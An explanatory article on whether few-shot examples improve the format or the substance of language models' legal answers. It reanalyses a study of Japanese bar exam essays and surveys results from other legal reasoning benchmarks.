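# Few-Shot Examples and Legal Reasoning: Why Language Models Learn the Format of an Answer More Readily than Its Substance

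## Format, substance and examples in a prompt

Few-shot prompting instructs a language model by showing it sample answers, without retraining it. The user writes a few questions with their answers into the prompt, the text that the model receives, and puts the real question after them. The technique takes little effort and helps on many tasks, including legal drafting. A prompt that contains three good legal memoranda tends to yield something that looks like a fourth, but the examples may not improve its legal substance. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, found that examples made complaints about format rare in model-written essays, while complaints about weak application of law to facts stayed common.

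### What a model does with a prompt

A language model is a program with billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training so that the program predicts well how a text continues. The model takes a prompt as a sequence of short pieces of text called tokens, computes which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. A question has a likely continuation, and so does a list of solved problems that ends with an unsolved one.

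Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, turned this into a general method. The usual practice at the time was fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by training it further on thousands of examples of a task. With GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 175 billion weights, they left the weights unchanged and put the examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. They called a prompt with an instruction and no examples zero-shot, a prompt with one example one-shot, and a prompt with several few-shot. Each sample question with its answer is an in-context example, which other writers call a "demonstration" or "exemplar". In-context learning is the change that a prompt's content makes to a model's behaviour without changing its weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

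"Learning" may be too strong a word for what a model does with examples in a prompt. Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), in *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting techniques, call the word misleading, because the examples may do no more than specify a task that the model could already perform. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the process as a form of pattern completion. But a worked answer contains several patterns at once, including its length, tone and layout, and the way it gets from the question to the result. Brown and colleagues had earlier written that, without examples, it can be hard to convey "the content or format of a task". Their example was a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, which leaves open both how the table should look and what belongs in it. One sample row would clarify much of both.

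Three short prompts show the difference. All of them ask whether a notice arrived in time, and the sample answers are in italics.

| Prompt | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | A notice is valid if it arrives within the limit. Limit 14 days, arrived on day 16. Valid? |
| Few-shot | Limit 10 days, arrived on day 8. Valid? *Yes.* Limit 30 days, arrived on day 31. Valid? *No.* Limit 14 days, arrived on day 16. Valid? |
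| Few-shot with chain of thought | Limit 10 days, arrived on day 8. Valid? *Day 8 is earlier than day 10, so the notice arrived within the limit. Yes.* Limit 30 days, arrived on day 31. Valid? *Day 31 is later than day 30, so the notice arrived too late. No.* Limit 14 days, arrived on day 16. Valid? |

Given the zero-shot prompt, a model might write "No", or three paragraphs that end with advice to see a lawyer. The few-shot prompt makes a one-word answer almost certain. The last prompt also asks for a chain of thought, the reasoning steps that a model writes out before its final answer.

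Adding worked reasoning to the examples can change whether a model's answer is correct as well as how it is laid out. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave a model a solved problem about tennis balls, either with only the answer, 11, or with the working included. The model then had to calculate how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6. It wrote 27 after the example with only the answer, and 9, which is correct, after the worked example. With eight worked examples, the largest models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. So examples can improve substance, at least in arithmetic and in some models. Smaller models given the same kind of prompt copied the step-by-step format but produced "fluent but illogical chains of thought" and did worse than with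 plain examples.

Newer models need less of this help. The instruction "Let's think step by step" can alone set off a chain of thought, without any examples, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes. Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to work through a long chain of thought before answering. Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and adjusts its weights towards the outputs that score well. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained one such model without any human-written reasoning to copy, and its accuracy on the 2024 round of AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In-context examples may add little to such a model except the house style.

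### How a legal answer is built

A law exam usually sets out some facts, and students must say what follows from them. In common-law countries, they learn to answer in four parts, known by their initials as IRAC. The issue is the legal question the facts raise. The rule is the statute or precedent that governs it. The application shows which facts satisfy or fail to satisfy each condition of the rule, which lawyers call an element. The conclusion answers the question.

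German law schools teach a close relative, the *Gutachtenstil* or appraisal style. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a set of German exam cases for testing language models, describes its four steps. The *Obersatz* names the norm to be tested, as a hypothesis. The *Definition* says what the norm's elements mean. The *Subsumtion* places the facts under those elements, and the *Ergebnis* states the result. The result has to come last, whereas a German court states it first and then gives its reasons.

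*Subsumtion* and the A in IRAC both refer to applying the rule to the facts. A student cannot copy this part of the answer from a textbook, because the textbook does not contain the facts of the case.

Suppose a statute punishes anyone who enters a dwelling at night, and defines night as the hours from 21:00 to 06:00. The accused enters a house at 20:40, when it is already dark, and leaves at 21:15. Nobody disputes that the house is a dwelling or that the accused entered it, so only the time is at issue. The German order starts with the hypothesis that the accused entered at night. By definition, night begins at 21:00. The accused entered at 20:40, before night began. Darkness makes no difference, because the statute defines night by clock time, and neither does the accused's presence in the house after 21:00, because the statute punishes only entry. The accused did not enter at night and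 is therefore not guilty.

Now take two exam answers to this case. One is tidy:

> *Issue.* Did the accused enter a dwelling at night within the meaning of the statute?
>
> *Rule.* The statute punishes any person who enters a dwelling at night. Night means the hours from 21:00 to 06:00.
>
> *Application.* The house is a dwelling, and the accused entered it. It was already dark when the accused entered. The accused therefore entered at night.
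>
> *Conclusion.* The accused is guilty.

The other is a set of notes:

> - not guilty
> - went in 20:40, night only starts 21:00
> - dark: irrelevant, clock decides
> - still there 21:15, but offence is entering, not staying

The tidy answer quotes the definition of night correctly and then decides the case on something else. A grader reading quickly can easily miss this mistake, because the answer has a paragraph headed "Application" where one is expected. Nagl and colleagues warn that "surface fluency can mask a missing *Subsumtion* step".

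### Two measurements

Format compliance is how closely an answer follows the requested form: layout, register, order of parts, citation style and, where software will read the output, machine-readable structure. Substantive accuracy is how correct the answer's issues, rules, application and conclusion are. If the examiner asked for an essay in IRAC form, the tidy answer complies fully with the format but is wrong on the two parts of substance that decide the case. The notes fail on format, but their law is correct, though they state the rule in little detail. If the examiner had asked for bullet points instead, the two answers would swap format scores and keep their substance scores.

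A model can also reach the correct verdict without getting the substance right. For example, "Not guilty, because the accused took nothing" gives the right verdict but a reason with no basis in the statute. *NitiBench+* (2026) tests models on Thai law using the Thai Bar Council's marking scale, which gives 0 to 1 point out of 10 for the right final answer with unusable reasoning, and 2 to 4 points for a wrong answer with good reasoning. In arithmetic, correct answers may usually come from correct reasoning. Wei and colleagues checked 50 problems that a model had solved correctly and found only two where it had reached the number by coincidence. A model is much more likely to be right by luck when it only has to choose between guilty and not guilty.

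Graders can score form and substance separately with a rubric, a list of criteria, often with points, for marking an answer. *BenGER* uses a 100-point rubric and classes three of its ten criteria as form: organisation (5 points), terminology (3) and formal correctness (2). The correct result is worth 20 points and the quality of subsumption 15. A rubric can be used by a human or by an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades the answers of people or other models.

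Many tests report one number instead. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026), a study of the exam's multiple-choice part, counts an answer as wrong if either the legal judgment or the required format is wrong. On bar exam questions, the tests behind *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a model for Japanese law, accept only the string of digits after a fixed marker and score anything else zero. This makes sense because the real exam has an answer sheet and a computer can do the marking. But the single number can rise even if the legal judgments haven't improved. Suppose half of a model's answers are legally right, 60% have the required form, and the two are independent. The score is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. If added examples raise format compliance to 95% without changing legal accuracy, the score rises to 47.5%. A reader who sees only the totals will probably credit the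 examples with better legal reasoning.

DeepSeek-AI rewarded format and substance separately when training its reasoning model. It gave one reward for a correct answer and another for enclosing the reasoning in the prescribed tags, and added the two with equal weight. The separation was incomplete, because the program that checked answers to mathematics problems needed the final answer in a specified format, such as inside a box.

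To show that examples change an answer's format but not its substance, an experimenter has to put the same questions to the same model with and without examples, and score every answer for format compliance and substantive accuracy. Format compliance should rise clearly, while substantive accuracy should hardly change. The sample has to be large enough to detect a worthwhile gain in accuracy; a lack of visible improvement in thirty answers proves very little. Layout could also influence the graders of substance. To prevent this, someone could recast every answer in the same form before grading, or the graders could record only which fact each answer relies on for each element.

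The choice of test cases matters too. The experimenter can pair the burglary case with one in which the accused enters at 21:10 on a midsummer evening, while it is still light, and is guilty. A model that judges by darkness gets both cases wrong, even if its answers follow IRAC perfectly, and a model that always acquits gets one right. Only a model that judges by clock time gets both right. The experimenter can also change the examples so that their law is wrong but their layout stays the same. If the new answers are then less legally accurate, the model was taking more than a template from the examples.

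### Features that belong to both

Some features of a legal answer, such as citations to authority, involve both form and substance. The order of a citation's numbers and abbreviations seems purely formal, although legal citation form is itself a body of rules. Whether the cited section exists and governs the point is a matter of substance. *BenGER*'s grading instructions put citation style under formal correctness, worth 2 points, and the choice of the right legal basis under a heading worth 10. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading open legal answers, similarly distinguishes a correct result that rests on authority from one that does not.

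The order of the elements is harder to classify as format or substance. It looks like format because a grader can check from the headings alone whether an answer addresses the elements one by one. But *BenGER* marks the sequence of examination together with the legal bases, and gives another 10 points for visibly using the four steps. German graders disagree about how to credit structure and method. Nagl reports a proposal to reserve 15 to 25% of the points for structure, appraisal style and language, but would rather credit method within each section, where it stays tied to checkable content.

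A writer who must deal with "at night" under its own heading, and set the definition next to the time of entry, is more likely to notice that 20:40 comes before 21:00. The form may therefore help with the reasoning, as written-out steps did in the arithmetic problems, which makes it hard to separate from substance. However, the tidy answer had the heading and the definition and still concluded that the defendant was guilty. The workable approach is to score such features twice. Whether the answer treats each element separately counts towards format compliance, and whether what it says about each element is correct counts towards substantive accuracy.

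## Japanese bar exam essays graded by law professors

The Japanese bar exam has a multiple-choice test and an essay test. Under the Ministry of Justice's marking rules, *司法試験における採点及び成績評価等の実施方法・基準について* (2016), the essays carry eight times the weight of the multiple-choice test in the final score. Researchers who test language models on this exam have still mostly used the multiple-choice questions, because a computer can mark them. Choi, Kasai and Sakaguchi, in *日本の司法試験を題材とした GPTモデルの評価*, gave GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 five years of questions on constitutional, civil and criminal law. The models got 30 to 40% right, well below the pass level. Their answers showed knowledge of many statutes and were good on legal theory, but poor on questions that depended on precedents.

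Choi and Sakaguchi then studied the essays with Hiroaki Yamada. Their 2026 paper is the main evidence that examples improve the form of a legal answer more than its reasoning, though the support is weaker than it first appears from the paper's counts.

### What the examiners look for

An essay question is a long story that raises several legal problems. Under the marking rules, examiners look mainly at how well a candidate analyses the facts, reasons, and interprets and applies the law, but they also consider the structure and writing of the whole essay. The rules set out four bands for a question worth 100 marks.

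| Band | Marks | Share of answers to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 75 to 100 | about 5% |
| Good | 58 to 74 | about 25% |
| Adequate | 42 to 57 | about 40% |
| Poor | 0 to 41 | about 30% |

The shares are a guide and do not bind the examiners.

Each year the examiners also publish remarks on the essays. The Ministry of Justice's *令和５年司法試験の採点実感（刑事系科目第１問）*, on the 2023 criminal papers, explains at length what the examiners mean by application. In the criminal law question, a gang planned to tell a victim a series of lies, ending with a request for cash that they claimed to need for an investigation. Fraud in Japanese law requires deceiving someone into handing over property. Candidates therefore had to explain how an attempt at fraud could begin before anybody had asked for the cash. They then had to identify when the attempt began in this case and explain what distinguished that moment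 from the time before.

Quite a few candidates copied facts from the question and said that these satisfied the rule, without explaining their legal significance. They got low marks, and the tidy burglary answer has much the same fault. The examiners preferred candidates who worked out how each act affected the later request for cash and the victim's decision to hand over two million yen.

In the criminal procedure question, police investigating an attempted robbery and murder took a suspect's rubbish bag from the collection point at his block of flats, and candidates had to weigh his privacy against the need to take the bag. Many used only the facts that suited their conclusion. They mentioned that a man who closely resembled the culprit had gone into the building, but left out that the bag was due for collection in about two hours and that the police had checked its features and taken only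 that one. Other candidates recited the legal tests correctly from memory but could not apply them to the facts.

Weak application is therefore a common fault in human essays, including those from the years that Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada used. Experts are used to criticizing this fault, so they may criticize it more readily in a model's essay.

Examiners gave some marks for form in the 2023 civil law paper. According to Japan's Ministry of Justice's *令和５年司法試験の採点実感（民事系科目第１問）*, they marked each question item by item and then gave further marks for how thorough and well constructed the whole answer was. But form without substance was not enough to do well. That year's constitutional law question concerned a plan to change survivors' pensions, which had three features that candidates ought to challenge, including a large gap between the ages at which widows and widowers would qualify. The ministry's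 *令和５年司法試験の採点実感（公法系科目第１問）* notes that merely raising all three, as a matter of form, did not earn a high mark. A total mark therefore reflects both format and substantive accuracy, but mostly substance.

### Nine answers to every question

The exam has seven compulsory essay questions each year, three in civil law and two each in public and criminal law. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada gave 21 questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams to each of three models: GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, both from OpenAI, and Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic.

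Each model answered every question under three prompts: zero-shot, few-shot, and few-shot with the text of the relevant statutes added. This produced nine essays per question and 63 per prompt, for a total of 189. One expert graded all the essays in a subject.

The models' essays averaged 25.6 marks out of 100, well within the lowest of the ministry's four bands. A human candidate who scores below 25% in any group of papers automatically fails the whole exam, so the models' average was barely above that cutoff.

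Human candidates do much better. The Japanese Ministry of Justice's *令和５年司法試験の採点結果* gives an average essay score of about 380 out of 800 in 2023 and 372 in 2022, or roughly 47% of the available marks, for everyone who had passed the multiple-choice test. Excluding candidates who fell below the 25% line, the averages were 392 and 387. About 97% of the 3,149 candidates in 2023 scored at least 25.6%, or 205 out of 800.

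This comparison is rough. The human totals include an elective paper, and the ministry rescales its examiners' marks before adding them up. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada could not reproduce the official marking exactly, and they advise caution in comparing their scores with those of real candidates. Strict marking could explain part of the gap, which exceeds 20 percentage points.

Adding examples hardly changed the scores of GPT-4o and o3, but the score of Claude 3 Opus rose by more than a third, from 22.3 to 30.4. That rise accounts for nearly all of the three models' average gain of about 3 marks. The total marks don't show whether the law in Claude's essays improved or only their layout. The graders' written comments are more useful for this, because they describe particular faults.

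### Complaints about format and about application

Comments were optional, and the experts left them on 104 of the 189 essays. They commented on 36 of the essays that models wrote without examples, and on 32 of those written with examples but without the statutes. The table gives the number of commented essays where the expert complained about format, and the number where the expert complained about weak application of law to facts.

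| Complaint | No examples | With examples | Fall, in percentage points | Rough 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 10 of 36 (27.8%) | 2 of 32 (6.3%) | 21.5 | 5 to 38 |
| Weak application | 13 of 36 (36.1%) | 10 of 32 (31.3%) | 4.9 | −18 to 27 |

The counts come from Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada. The last two columns, and the statistics in the rest of this discussion of the comments, were calculated from those counts and are not results of the study. A negative fall means a rise, and a 95% interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well.

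Of the 68 essays that received comments, 12 drew a complaint about format, 10 of the 36 written without examples and 2 of the 32 written with them. Fisher's exact test is a standard way to check whether a difference between two small groups could easily be chance. If examples made no difference, the 12 complaints would fall at random among the 68 essays. The test adds up the probabilities, under that assumption, of every split at least as unlikely as the actual one. The two-sided result is about 0.03, which means a split this uneven would turn up by chance in roughly one experiment out of 40.

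The result holds when the essays without a comment are included. If those essays are counted as having no complaint, the totals are 10 of 63 for one prompt and 2 of 63 for the other, and the p-value is again about 0.03. But the result depends on so few complaints that one expert's taste in headings could change it. With 9 complaints instead of 10 among the 36 essays, the p-value would be about 0.05, and with 8 it would be about 0.09.

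For application, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.8, so chance could easily produce a difference of this size. The examples may still have affected application, because the interval runs from a rise of 18 points in the share of complaints to a fall of 27. A fall of 27 points would be a large improvement, from 36% to 9%, while a rise of 18 points would mean that more than half the commented essays had the fault. Thirty-odd essays on each side are too few to tell these possibilities apart.

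The counts indicate that weak application remained common even with examples in the prompt. Experts complained of it in 10 of the 32 essays that received comments, or 31% (95% interval about 18 to 49%).

The claim that examples help format more than substance requires comparing the two falls directly. Format complaints fell by about 17 points more than substance complaints. If the two kinds of complaint were independent, the rough interval for that difference would run from −11 to 45 points, which includes zero. The data therefore do not establish that examples reduce format complaints more than substance complaints, even though only the fall in format complaints is statistically clear.

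An experimenter would need about 90 commented essays for each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting that examples had halved the complaints about application, and about 330 to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 36% to 26%. The study would have had 63 even if the experts had commented on every essay.

### What lies behind the comments

All these formulas treat the comments as independent, which they are not. Up to three essays under each prompt answer the same question, and one expert wrote all the comments in each subject. An expert who dislikes bullet points will object to them in essay after essay. If one or two people made most of the ten complaints about format, the intervals are too narrow.

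The comments were also optional, which could hide an improvement in application. Experts who commented may have tended to mention only an essay's worst flaw. If so, an essay with a bad layout and weak application would get a comment about its layout. Once examples had fixed the layout, the expert would criticize the application instead, even though the reasoning was no worse than before.

In an extreme case, no essay drew both complaints, and every essay with a format complaint also had weak application that nobody mentioned. Counting the ten such essays written without examples would raise the share with weak application from the 36% in the table to 64% (23 of 36 commented essays). With examples, there were only two such essays, and counting them would give 37.5% (12 of 32). A large improvement in application would then have looked like almost none. Nothing suggests that the experts commented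 this way, but we can't rule it out because comments were optional. A checklist that required the experts to judge application in every essay could settle the question.

Format and substance are also hard to separate. The ministry's examiners gave low marks to 2023 candidates whose essays left it unclear whether a passage was stating a rule or applying one. That fault, like a muddled order of elements, involves both. If examples teach a model to put the rule in one paragraph and the facts in the next, such complaints should become rarer, but which row of the table shows the change depends on how the comments were sorted.

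The counts combine the three models, so they don't show which models' essays drew fewer complaints about format. If the complaints disappeared mainly from the essays of Claude 3 Opus, the only model whose marks rose much with examples, the better layout may explain some of its extra marks. If they disappeared mainly from the essays of GPT-4o and o3, whose marks hardly moved, that would be the clearest support for the general claim, because the experts would have found the essays better laid out and still given them almost the same marks.

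### More marks and more citations for Claude 3 Opus

Claude 3 Opus's gain of 8.1 marks is the strongest evidence in the study that examples affect more than appearance. But it is an average over only 21 essays for each prompt, and the largest gain among three models. How far chance could explain it depends on how much the gain varied between questions. If the standard deviation of the gain were 15 marks, the 95% interval would run from about 1 to 15 marks, and if it were 20, the interval would include zero.

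Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada also counted hallucinations, meaning mentions of laws or precedents with no basis in the real ones. Their counts for Claude show another change in its essays. The last three columns are calculated from the first two.

| Prompt | Mentions of laws and precedents | False mentions | False share | True mentions | False mentions per essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 144 | 21 | 14.6% | 123 | 1.0 |
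| With examples | 301 | 53 | 17.6% | 248 | 2.5 |

Claude referred to legal authority about twice as often when the prompt included examples. Model essays in law usually cite many statutes and cases, and a language model that continues the pattern will probably do the same. The share of references that were false hardly changed, and the difference of 3 percentage points is well within what chance could produce.

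Whether this improved the essays depends on who uses them. An examiner sees twice as many correct authorities and may reward them. The 2023 constitutional law question required candidates to argue in the light of precedent and scholarship, and the examiners singled out essays that mentioned no precedents. An essay with more citations could earn extra marks on a question like that, even if a few of the cases did not exist. A lawyer who has to sign the document must check twice as many citations, of which two or three are false instead of one, and this could make Claude's work more dangerous to rely on.

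False mentions were much rarer under the third prompt, in which Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada added the relevant statutes to the examples. Claude's rate fell to 5.1%, and the other two models also had lower rates than under either of the other prompts. The reasoning model, o3, hallucinated more often than the others.

The statutes helped because a model with the text of a provision in its prompt can copy the number and wording instead of recalling them from training. This makes the rule in an essay more reliable, but it does not necessarily improve the application. Like the weak human candidates of 2023, a model that has the correct rule must still apply it to the facts. The statutes also do not supply precedents, which were the weak point of the older GPT models in the multiple-choice study by Choi and colleagues.

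The prompts also never included the statutes without the examples. A fourth prompt, with the statutes but no sample answers, would have shown how much each contributed to the third prompt's accuracy, and whether a model needs any examples once it has the statutes. That experiment would probably be more useful to a law office deciding what to put in a prompt.

### One expert per subject

The real exam takes precautions against strict and lenient markers that this experiment could not afford. Several examiners mark each answer to a question, and the score is the average of their marks after an adjustment. Japan's Ministry of Justice gives the formula, which in modern notation is:

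adjusted mark = k × (x − m) / s + M

Here x is the raw mark, m is the average of this examiner's marks, and s is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread. The factor k depends on how many marks the question carries, and M is the average across all subjects. Suppose two examiners each give an essay 30 marks, but the first gives 25 on average and the second gives 40. The first examiner's 30 is above that examiner's average and the second's is below, so the first becomes a higher final mark.

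Because only one expert graded each subject, it is impossible to tell whether low scores in a subject reflect its difficulty or a strict grader. This matters a good deal for the overall average of 25.6 and for any comparison with human candidates, but less for the comparison between prompts, because the same expert graded the essays with and without examples, and general strictness affects both equally.

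A grader's strictness about one particular thing does not cancel out in this way. If an expert takes off many marks for layout, examples that fix the layout will raise scores in that subject a lot, but they won't help under a grader who ignores layout. Having a second expert grade each essay would have shown how much of the effect depended on the grader. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners marked the Thai bar essays, so their disagreement can be measured.

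Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada acknowledge the problem and attribute it to the cost and time of having law professors mark 189 essays, and to the special knowledge that each subject demands.

### Newer models and the same essays

The results also describe models that their developers have since replaced. Claude 3 Opus and the version of GPT-4o in the study date from 2024, and o3 dates from 2025. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada call their findings a snapshot and warn that these may not carry over to later versions or to models with other tools. A newer model might write a proper Japanese legal essay without any examples, leaving few complaints about format for examples to remove. It might also apply the law better. Either change would affect how much the findings matter, though they would still hold for the three older models.

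A second round of grading on the same essays would be the natural check on the results. The three researchers had said they would put the questions, the models' essays and the experts' evaluations online. Tokyo Metropolitan University, where Yamada works, reports that Choi presented the study at the main conference of ICAIL 2026, an international meeting on AI and law. The publication list of Yamada's laboratory, current to 22 July, includes the conference paper but no follow-up and no separate release of the data (Tokyo Metropolitan University, 2026).

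Work on newer models has so far used other tests. *XLaw-JP-27B*, from October 2026, reports its model's results on the multiple-choice part of the same exam. In *LegalRikai*, Fujita, Naraki and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 long tasks from Japanese corporate practice. Both are useful tests of legal ability, but neither tries a newer model on the 21 essay questions with and without sample answers.

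The exam questions are public, so anyone can run a current model on them today. The expensive part is the grading.

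## Shorter legal tests: examples of answers and examples of method

A computer can mark short questions with fixed answers, so these tests can be much larger than those using the Japanese essays. But the score depends only on the final answer, so lucky guesses and unreadable output can distort it.

On shorter legal tests, examples that show only answers have often lowered accuracy, while some examples that show a method have raised it.

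### Tests where examples lowered accuracy

*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) used 175 multiple-choice questions on US civil procedure, the rules for conducting a lawsuit. The questions come from a guide for law students, and each has a passage explaining the relevant law, so a model has to understand and apply the rules but not recall them. All the prompts asked for a chain of thought.

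| Model | Examples in the few-shot prompt | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 53.7% | 52.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1 | 76.7% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 82.6% | 80.2% |

All three models scored higher without examples, but the largest difference was about nine questions, and GPT-4o's was about four. Mishra and colleagues also report that GPT-4o scored 73.7% on the same questions, again without examples and with a chain of thought. Its two scores without examples therefore differ by nine points, nearly four times the apparent effect of the examples. The comparison gives no sign that examples helped, but it is weak evidence that they did harm.

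To find out where the reasoning failed, four student annotators checked 120 chains of thought that four models had written without examples, 30 from each model. They compared each step with an expert's answer and sorted the errors into three kinds.

| Error in a step | Meaning | Count in 537 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | Misreads, leaves out or misapplies part of the law, the facts or the answer options | 115 |
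| Factual hallucination | Contradicts the facts of the case or invents new ones | 8 |
| Irrelevant premise | Adds a point that does not help to answer the question | 8 |

About one step in five contained a misinterpretation. In one question, Marla has moved from Montana to Denver for a two-year course and doesn't know whether she will stay. Her domicile is the place where she lives and intends to remain indefinitely. Many models had this rule available but chose Montana because the course lasts only two years. They misinterpreted "indefinitely", which here means without a definite plan to leave. Marla has no such plan, so her domicile is in Colorado.

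The misinterpretation category includes misunderstanding a rule, misunderstanding the situation, and applying a rule wrongly or incompletely, so the count doesn't separate errors in reading from errors in applying rules to the facts. It does show that these models seldom went wrong by inventing facts.

The annotators also classified the conclusions. A wrong conclusion could follow from false or incomplete premises. A right conclusion could also follow from false or incomplete premises, or it could name the correct option but misstate its content. Of the 70 wrong conclusions, 59 followed from a false premise. Of the 48 right ones, 13 had one of these three flaws.

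Mishra and colleagues then used GPT-4o to judge the answers to all 175 questions. GPT-4o's own answers were right 73.7% of the time, but only 44.5% were both right and free of reasoning errors. The judge was probably too strict, since it accepted only 12 of the 16 GPT-4-turbo answers that the annotators had found faultless.

An older model, GPT-3, lost much more in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023). The paper gave it 100 short cases on US tax law and asked whether a statement about each one was correct, such as that a certain provision applied to a taxpayer. With the statute in the prompt, GPT-3 got 71 right without examples and 48 with four, a fall of 23 points (rough 95% interval calculated from the two scores, 10 to 36). The examples gave only a one-word answer to each case. When the prompt also included "Let's think step by step",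 the scores were 65 without examples and 60 with them. Without the text of the statute, four examples raised the score from 38 to 53, but guessing would give about 50.

*LAMUS* (Wang, Pobbathi and Chen, 2026) tests a different skill, labelling sentences from Texas criminal court opinions as fact, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion or other. Examples lowered the accuracy of five of the six models prompted. LLaMA-3-8B fell from 65.4% to 45.8%, and SaulLM-54B, a model trained on legal texts, fell from 67.4% to 64.8%. Even the scores without examples were poor, since labelling every test sentence "fact" would have been 62% accurate.

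The sixth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 5.41% under every prompt, exactly the share of test sentences whose correct label was "other" (35 out of 647). A marking program that labeled every unreadable answer "other" would produce this score regardless of what the model knew about law. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to limited capacity and parsing problems, but the match with the "other" category suggests that parsing was the cause.

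The wording around the examples also mattered. With five examples, LLaMA-3-8B scored 50.5% under one prompt template and 65.1% under another. Under the second template, using 5 to 40 examples lowered its score by one to two points, and using 100 lowered it by 13.

Wang and colleagues suggest that their sample sentences were too generic for the language of Texas courts, and that the model matched surface features instead of learning the categories. The mix of labels may also have caused errors. The samples came in groups of five, one sentence per category, whereas most test sentences were facts. A model that reproduced the samples' even mix would label too few sentences as facts.

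### Small gains in 405 experiments

Wang and colleagues advise against few-shot prompts for classifying legal sentences, but Vaddi's *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) recommends them as the default for small models. Vaddi tested nine models with five kinds of prompt on three legal tests, and ran each combination on three samples of questions, for a total of 405 experiments. The table gives average accuracy for the three kinds of prompt that did not include retrieved passages.

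| Test | Task | Direct question | Three examples | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContractNLI | Decide whether a contract clause supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither | 57.0% | 60.8% | 65.5% |
| CaseHOLD | Choose which of five legal holdings fits a gap in a court opinion | 53.7% | 53.2% | 37.7% |
| ECtHR | Name every article of the European Convention on Human Rights that a state violated | 4.9% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
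| Mean | | 38.5% | 39.7% | 34.8% |

Few-shot prompts had the highest mean score and were not the worst on any test, so Vaddi calls them the most consistent strategy. But they scored only 1.2 points higher on average than direct questions, and almost all of that gain came from ContractNLI.

Nearly all of the gain on ContractNLI came from the three models that scored lowest without examples. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 27.3% to 42.1%, Gemma-3n from 60.5% to 71.9%, and Nemotron-9B from 10.1% to 17.5%. The other six barely changed on average. Without examples, Llama-3.2-3B and Nemotron-9B scored below the 33% expected from random guessing, which suggests they had trouble with the task or its labels as well as with contract law.

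Formatting caused part of that trouble. Across all five kinds of prompt, about 30% of Nemotron's outputs on ContractNLI contained no readable answer, and Vaddi counted these as wrong. Llama-3.2-3B almost always gave a readable answer, so the examples must have changed which label it chose.

The marking method could also explain some of the large drop in CaseHOLD scores when models wrote out their reasoning. If an output contains several valid labels, the marking program can take the first one, so a model that discusses option A before choosing D may get no credit. Vaddi suggests that models lose track of the multiple-choice format during a long answer. Under either explanation, the drop is poor evidence that reasoning makes models worse at finding the right precedent.

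### One worked example of a different rule

Servantez, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Logic*, designed an example to teach a method. They based it on the application step of IRAC, in which lawyers decide a rule's elements one by one and then combine the results. Their prompt works through one case this way, then presents a new case under a different rule. The model can reuse the example's procedure but not its rule or facts.

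The table applies the six steps to the burglary case.

| Step | What it involves | Burglary case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Structured input | Label the rule, the facts and the issue | Rule: anyone who enters a dwelling at night is guilty; night is 21:00 to 06:00. Facts: the accused entered a house at 20:40, in the dark, and left at 21:15. Issue: is the accused guilty? |
| 2. Rule decomposition | Split the rule into elements and give each a letter | A: the accused entered. B: the place was a dwelling. C: the entry was between 21:00 and 06:00. |
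| 3. Logical expression | Write down how the elements combine | A and B and C |
| 4. Question answering | Turn each element into a question, then give a reason and an answer | A: the accused went in, so true. B: a house is a dwelling, so true. C: 20:40 is before 21:00, so false. |
| 5. Element recomposition | Put the answers into the expression | True and true and false |
| 6. Resolve expression | Work out the result | False: not guilty |

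The legal work is in steps 2 to 4. If the model writes element C as "it was night", it may decide step 4 by whether it was dark, as the tidy exam answer did. Steps 5 and 6 will then produce a wrong conviction even though their logic is correct.

Steps 3, 5 and 6 are meant to stop a model from deciding every element correctly and then combining them wrongly. Suppose the statute punished anyone who "enters or remains in" a dwelling at night. The expression would be B and (C or D), where D means that the accused was in the dwelling between 21:00 and 06:00. The accused stayed until 21:15, so the expression becomes true and (false or true), which is true, and the accused is guilty. A model that stopped after finding that the entry was too early would wrongly acquit.

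Servantez and colleagues found GPT-4 making a similar mistake after a different kind of example. The question was whether a state's courts had jurisdiction over a defendant, and living in the state was enough to establish it. GPT-4 correctly found that the defendant lived there but still concluded that the courts had no jurisdiction.

The eight tasks used to test the method come from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, and involve three rules. In the table, every score column after the first is for a prompt with one example of a different rule.

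| Model | No example | Answer only | Ordinary chain of thought | Chain of Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76.3% | 72.6% | 70.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4 | 90.4% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
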